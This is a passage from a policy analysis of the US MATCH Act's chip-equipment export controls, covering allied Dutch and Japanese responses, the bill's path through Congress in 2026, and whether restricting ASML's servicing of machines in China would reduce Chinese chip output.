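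ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster, as Stanciuc reported. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who now chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably will not be able to "for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). Both could be right, since controls might speed up the development of Chinese tools and still leave China's advanced fabs dependent on foreign ones for several years. But Chinese toolmakers already have a strong reason to develop their own tools, because the existing controls have shown Chinese fabs how easily they can lose a foreign supplier. Dassen would need to show that the additional restrictions add much to that motive.

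Some of the disagreement is about aims rather than methods. Nick Reiners argues in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, that European governments do not share the US interest in undermining China's AI sector. In his view, the EU even benefits when Chinese developers compete with the leading American AI companies. He also says that the EU is already becoming tougher on China for economic reasons, and that American pressure could backfire by strengthening anti-American and pro-Chinese politicians (Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*). If he is right about European aims, more time for talks would not be enough to produce agreement.

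### Japan and China

The Dutch and Japanese governments declined to comment publicly when the bill first appeared, according to Tom's Hardware. The Dutch have since spoken out.

A deal could be easier to reach with Japan than with the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam, so it would not lose customers to them under an agreement that held all three to the same rules. ASML has no American rival, but its Chinese customers would lose a machine they cannot replace. Tokyo Electron is probably more worried about the Chinese toolmakers that are catching up in etching and deposition.

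China condemned the bill in July, after reports that senators would add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest, and urged the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling" Chinese companies (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

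The Netherlands has reason to worry about retaliation, although the statement contained no specific threat. China imposed export controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to US trade measures, and these also hurt European companies. Reiners thinks Beijing might make an example of the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. If the control were imposed, the Dutch could suffer retaliation for a policy they had not chosen.

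### What earlier pressure achieved

The October 2022 controls are the obvious test of the US acting first and alone. Japan and the Netherlands both introduced licence requirements within a year. The US rules may not have been the only cause, since American diplomats were also lobbying hard, but they did not stop the allies from cooperating. Stan notes that the Dutch criticised US restrictions in 2023 but still adopted their own that year.

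The allies have only partly matched the US controls, however. In the nearly four years since the January 2023 understanding, talks without a deadline have mostly produced longer lists of controlled machines, not the broad controls on advanced fabs that Washington adopted at the start. McCaul is wrong that the allies did not follow at all, but he has good reason to think that further talks without a deadline would leave much of the gap.

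The 2024 switch from US to Dutch licences for ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i comes closer to what the MATCH Act proposes. The US had imposed a control, and the Netherlands replaced it with its own. Similarly, under the MATCH Act, US officials could lift American controls if the Netherlands adopted matching ones.

But this was a small case, involving two models, and the Dutch remained free to approve sales. Under the MATCH Act, they would keep the formal power to issue licences, but Washington would decide in advance how they should rule on nearly all applications. The Dutch could reasonably object that this leaves them little choice.

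Supporters of agreed controls could also point to EUV, where American persuasion led to a Dutch decision that has lasted since 2019. That is good evidence that a control can work without a threat to impose it. Whether persuasion would work again is less clear, because the request is now much larger. ASML's immediate loss in 2019 was a single machine, whereas immersion machines have been a large part of its business in China.

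Allied toolmakers might respond to imposed controls by removing American parts. This would be difficult because some of those parts have no foreign substitute, as McGuire told Congress. The act would make it even harder to escape the controls this way. All three versions could cover a foreign tool that contains any amount of controlled American content, or that contains chips presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. Most modern chips would probably qualify, because American toolmakers supply leading fabs around the world. ASML could therefore replace every American component in a machine and still fall under US rules because of the machine's chips.

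That makes a quick escape unlikely, but American suppliers could still lose sales in the long term. Where a European or Japanese part is nearly as good, an allied toolmaker would have a new reason to choose it. CSIS has already described Chinese fabs designing American tools out of their production lines for similar reasons. The five-year limit in the House versions, which the Senate bill lacks, weakens the incentive somewhat because a redesign might take most of that time.

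Agreed controls are also easier to enforce. Dutch officials can inspect ASML's exports and refuse a licence under Dutch law. If the United States imposed the rule over Dutch objections, it would depend more on its control over American parts and on the threat of penalties. ASML would probably comply because it relies heavily on American suppliers, but Washington could expect less help from the Dutch in finding smaller companies that did not comply.

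On balance, the record supports setting a deadline, because the allies have tended to respond to past pressure by writing rules of their own. The record gives less support to a deadline as short as 150 days, which could trigger US controls on a government already preparing to comply.

### Where the bill stands

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act in April. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank. The House and Senate then had to agree on a common text. According to Reiners, the act looked unlikely to become law until November, when new revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips into China strengthened supporters of tighter controls.

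Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among congressional leaders. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He agreed the same day to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, says House and Senate leaders had already accepted the measures and expected to release the package within days. Faisal gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, so negotiators appear to have preferred that to the substitute's 240.

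As of 4 December, the act was close to becoming law. Both chambers still had to approve the final defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, and Trump had to sign it.

Reiners expects the White House to have some discretion over how aggressively it applies the act, and thinks Trump might not enforce its toughest provisions because he wants good relations with Xi Jinping. Trump's administration has loosened some chip controls, including by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, as Chow notes. Weak enforcement would suit the Dutch for a time, but ASML could still face those provisions if Trump changed his mind or a stricter president took office. It would also make McCaul's threat weaker than the act's text suggests, because the allies have less reason to meet a deadline if they expect Washington not to enforce it.

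## Servicing machines already in China

In his April 2026 speech, McCaul told the Foreign Affairs Committee that if the United States and its allies "stop the tools and the technicians", they can "stop the CCP's progress". The text his office published does not mention technicians again, so it is unclear which machines and fabs he meant. His letters to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024 had focused on American licences and enforcement.

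Chinese fabs do depend on foreign engineers. Whether their progress would stop without them is much less certain.

### What foreign engineers do

Besides repairs, the MATCH Act's definition of servicing includes installation, calibration, software updates, training, troubleshooting and adjustments to the customer's production process, whether an engineer does the work in person or remotely. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to maintain and calibrate tools and swap parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance that its immersion machines need, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

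A fab that lost this support would lose output whenever a broken machine went unrepaired. Its yield, the share of chips that work, would probably suffer earlier, because a machine that drifts out of calibration still prints wafers but with worse overlay. Overlay matters most when a fab prints an advanced chip's finest layers in several passes, so the machine might still be good enough for a simpler chip that needs only one pass per layer.

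A ban on sales does not affect machines already in China. CNAS says ASML's servicing could extend a machine's life to 30 years, so one that arrived in 2024 might still be making chips in the 2050s. Some machines at advanced fabs arrived before the controls took effect, or came illegally through companies that the controls did not cover.

US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing machines at SMIC's 7 nm plant, but ASML's engineers generally can, because Dutch and Japanese rules don't restrict most servicing. The Dutch government can hold up some repairs by refusing a licence for a specially designed part, but CNAS found in December 2025 that ASML was still servicing machines in China. US policy still lets companies service some restricted tools at approved buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*.

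### How much a ban would reduce output

CNAS expects that cutting off maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's immersion fleet within a year. This is an expert judgement with little published support, based on one unnamed specialist in chip manufacturing who said that ASML's tools need maintenance by the company about every six months. On that schedule, a machine would miss about two services in a year, but CNAS does not estimate how much output or precision it would lose after each missed service.

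ChinaTalk reports a stronger view, that all these tools would be inoperable within a year, but attributes it only to "some experts". The six-month interval also appears in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank. That report cites CNAS for the interval, so it is not independent evidence.

The American Enterprise Institute report is more useful on the size of the fleet, which it puts at several hundred machines. It estimates what China gained in 2024 alone as follows:

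1. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide that year.
2. Chinese buyers took about 70% of them, or roughly 90 machines.
3. Most could expose at least 275 wafers an hour. A machine that ran at that rate all year without stopping would make about 2.4 million passes.
4. Allowing for repeated exposures, the 90 machines could support "several million" wafers of 7 nm-class chips a year.

The last step's estimate of "several million" wafers is generous. Ninety machines at 2.4 million passes each would make 216 million passes. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the fab has to double or quadruple about a dozen of them. If immersion machines did all this work, each wafer would need roughly 90 to 115 passes, so the machines could process about 2 million wafers. They could reach several million only if other machines printed many of the simpler layers. Both figures also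 assume that the machines never stop and that fabs use all of them for 7 nm chips, although many buyers make memory or ordinary chips.

Even so, the fleet's capacity far exceeds what Huawei needs. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Huawei's 2026 target is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in its AI chips. If each wafer yielded only ten working dies, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers, less than a tenth of the 2 million.

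This weakens the argument that a servicing ban would stop China. If fabs could prioritize AI chips, they could lose many machines and still print the dies Huawei wants. They could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running. But AI chips need the best-aligned machines, so a loss of precision would hurt their production more than the number of working machines suggests. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process may already yield as few as 20% working chips, and worse alignment would reduce that further.

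A ban would therefore probably make China's advanced chips increasingly scarce and expensive. CNAS makes a more modest claim than McCaul, saying only that a ban would help preserve the American lead in computing power.

### The case against a ban

The most serious practical objection is that Chinese engineers would learn to service the machines themselves. Critics of the act argue that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the machines they already have, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a summary by the Dutch technology site IO+ of reporting in the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Chinese fabs have reportedly already upgraded imported ASML machines, so they can probably do some of the maintenance too. A Chinese start-up, Yuliangsheng, has also built an immersion machine that SMIC is testing.

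CNAS replies that China has been trying to replace foreign tools for more than a decade and will continue whatever the allies do. It adds that China has few engineers with the right skills, and that those who keep old ASML machines running are not developing new Chinese ones. This is a good short-term answer to the claim that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking. It is less convincing over ten years, because engineers who had to repair ASML's machines would learn a great deal about how to build them.

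Stockpiled spare parts would also reduce the effect of the controls. Chinese fabs have had years of warning, and the act would give them several more months while the allies negotiated. If officials extend the deadline, the act requires them to report what they have done to stop China stockpiling equipment, which it defines to include components. But it does not require such a report for the original negotiating period, when fabs would have the same reason to stock up.

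ASML would lose money. IO+ gives the usual estimate of its service revenue in China as $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but says that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. The larger figure includes new machines, so it reflects the effect of the whole act, not only a servicing ban. A servicing ban could also reduce sales of new machines, because a fab has little reason to buy a machine that nobody can maintain. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects the construction of new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

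CNAS accepts that allied toolmakers would bear the losses while American chipmakers and AI companies would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but it considers those losses modest compared with the danger of Chinese superiority in AI. That is unlikely to persuade the Dutch, who would be losing business for others' benefit. A better reply is that American toolmakers have already had to stop servicing machines at China's advanced fabs.

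ASML's existing contracts raise a legal problem that money alone would not solve. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, a foreign company could face heavy penalties for dropping a contract because of another country's sanctions. IO+ notes that ASML might be unable to obey American law without breaking Chinese rules. A Dutch ban might not help, since Beijing could treat it as a foreign sanction too.

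CNAS argues that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired some tools in breach of US export controls, which gives governments a legal basis for stopping maintenance. Later versions of the act would use General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule that forbids anyone from servicing an item covered by US export rules if they know it was exported in violation of those rules. But the rule would not cover machines that ASML sold lawfully, which are most of its machines in China, and China's penalties could apply whether or not the sale was lawful.

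A ban could also deprive the allies of information. American officials need Chinese permission to inspect a fab. They can wait weeks or months for it, and Chinese security personnel escort them during the visit. ASML's engineers are inside the fabs far more often, and if they left, the Dutch government would lose a possible source on where machines are and what they make. Supporters of a ban can reply that the engineers' presence has not kept the machines out of advanced production. A licensing system might work better than a ban here, because ASML would have to tell officials about each job before doing it.

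Finally, a broad ban would affect ordinary chips. China had 31% of the world's capacity for older types of chip in 2023, according to TrendForce figures in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024). A shortage would hurt buyers well outside China. Governments could avoid most of the damage by limiting a ban to advanced fabs, but a company could then move machines or wafers between neighbouring plants.

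The American Enterprise Institute wants to end servicing for any machine that can make near-frontier chips, whoever owns it, so that an unlisted fab could not maintain one. This would close the gap between neighbouring plants, but it would also take engineers away from every ordinary fab with a capable enough immersion machine, a harm the institute would accept.

### From a ban to a licence

In 2024, the Biden administration reportedly urged the Dutch government to make companies stop servicing sensitive tools they had sold to Chinese customers before Dutch controls took full effect that January. Lim reported that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, would join a delegation to the Netherlands the following week. The request evidently did not end the practice, since ASML was still servicing machines in China at the end of 2025.

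In February 2026, eight members of the House wrote to the Trump administration, asking it to try again. Brian Mast and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter. John Moolenaar and Michael Baumgartner also signed it, but McCaul is not on the list of signatories in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2026).

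The signatories were more cautious about servicing than about sales. They wanted deadlines for the allies to stop selling the most important tools anywhere in China, and American action if the allies missed them. On servicing, they asked the administration only to work with allies on country-wide limits "to the extent feasible". But they gave a strong reason for acting, saying that many of these tools had already reached restricted fabs and still needed extensive maintenance.

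Baumgartner's original House bill of 2 April went much further and would have stopped almost all servicing. It required a licence for all servicing at the fabs it covered and required officials to refuse every application. It also included servicing in its country-wide controls, so ASML could not have maintained an immersion machine even at a Chinese-owned fab that made only ordinary chips.

Two weeks later, on 16 April, the bill's sponsors circulated a softer draft, which Tom's Hardware said eased the pressure on ASML's maintenance contracts. Baumgartner then offered the committee a substitute that still required a licence for servicing but no longer required officials to refuse it.

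McCaul promised on 23 April to stop the technicians, but the substitute, dated 20 April, no longer required this. He also cited the original bill's 150-day deadline rather than the substitute's 240 days, so he may have been working from the earlier text.

Baumgartner's June proposal to add the act to the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the softer terms. A clause in both texts would require officials to certify each year that they or an ally review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase could refer to the presumption of denial for sales, which the preceding clause describes, or it could mean that American and allied officials use the same test. The clauses that create the servicing requirement do not mention denial.

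The June text also requires less of the allies on servicing than on sales. To pass at the deadline, an ally would have to require licences for servicing the listed tools, including immersion machines, anywhere in China. For all other tools at advanced fabs, the test covers only exports and transfers. Japan could therefore pass while Tokyo Electron's engineers kept maintaining unlisted tools at those fabs, although the annual certification would still put pressure on Japan to require licences for that work.

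The compromise appears to have survived the final negotiations. Faisal reported on 4 December that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not be banned from doing so. That matches the April and June texts, though congressional leaders had not yet released the final one. If the Netherlands adopted matching controls, ASML could apply to the Dutch government instead.

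This falls well short of what McCaul asked for. An administration could stop the technicians by refusing every application, but it could also approve the applications and leave the machines running much as they do now. ASML's engineers could then keep working at an advanced Chinese fab from which American toolmakers have had to withdraw theirs.
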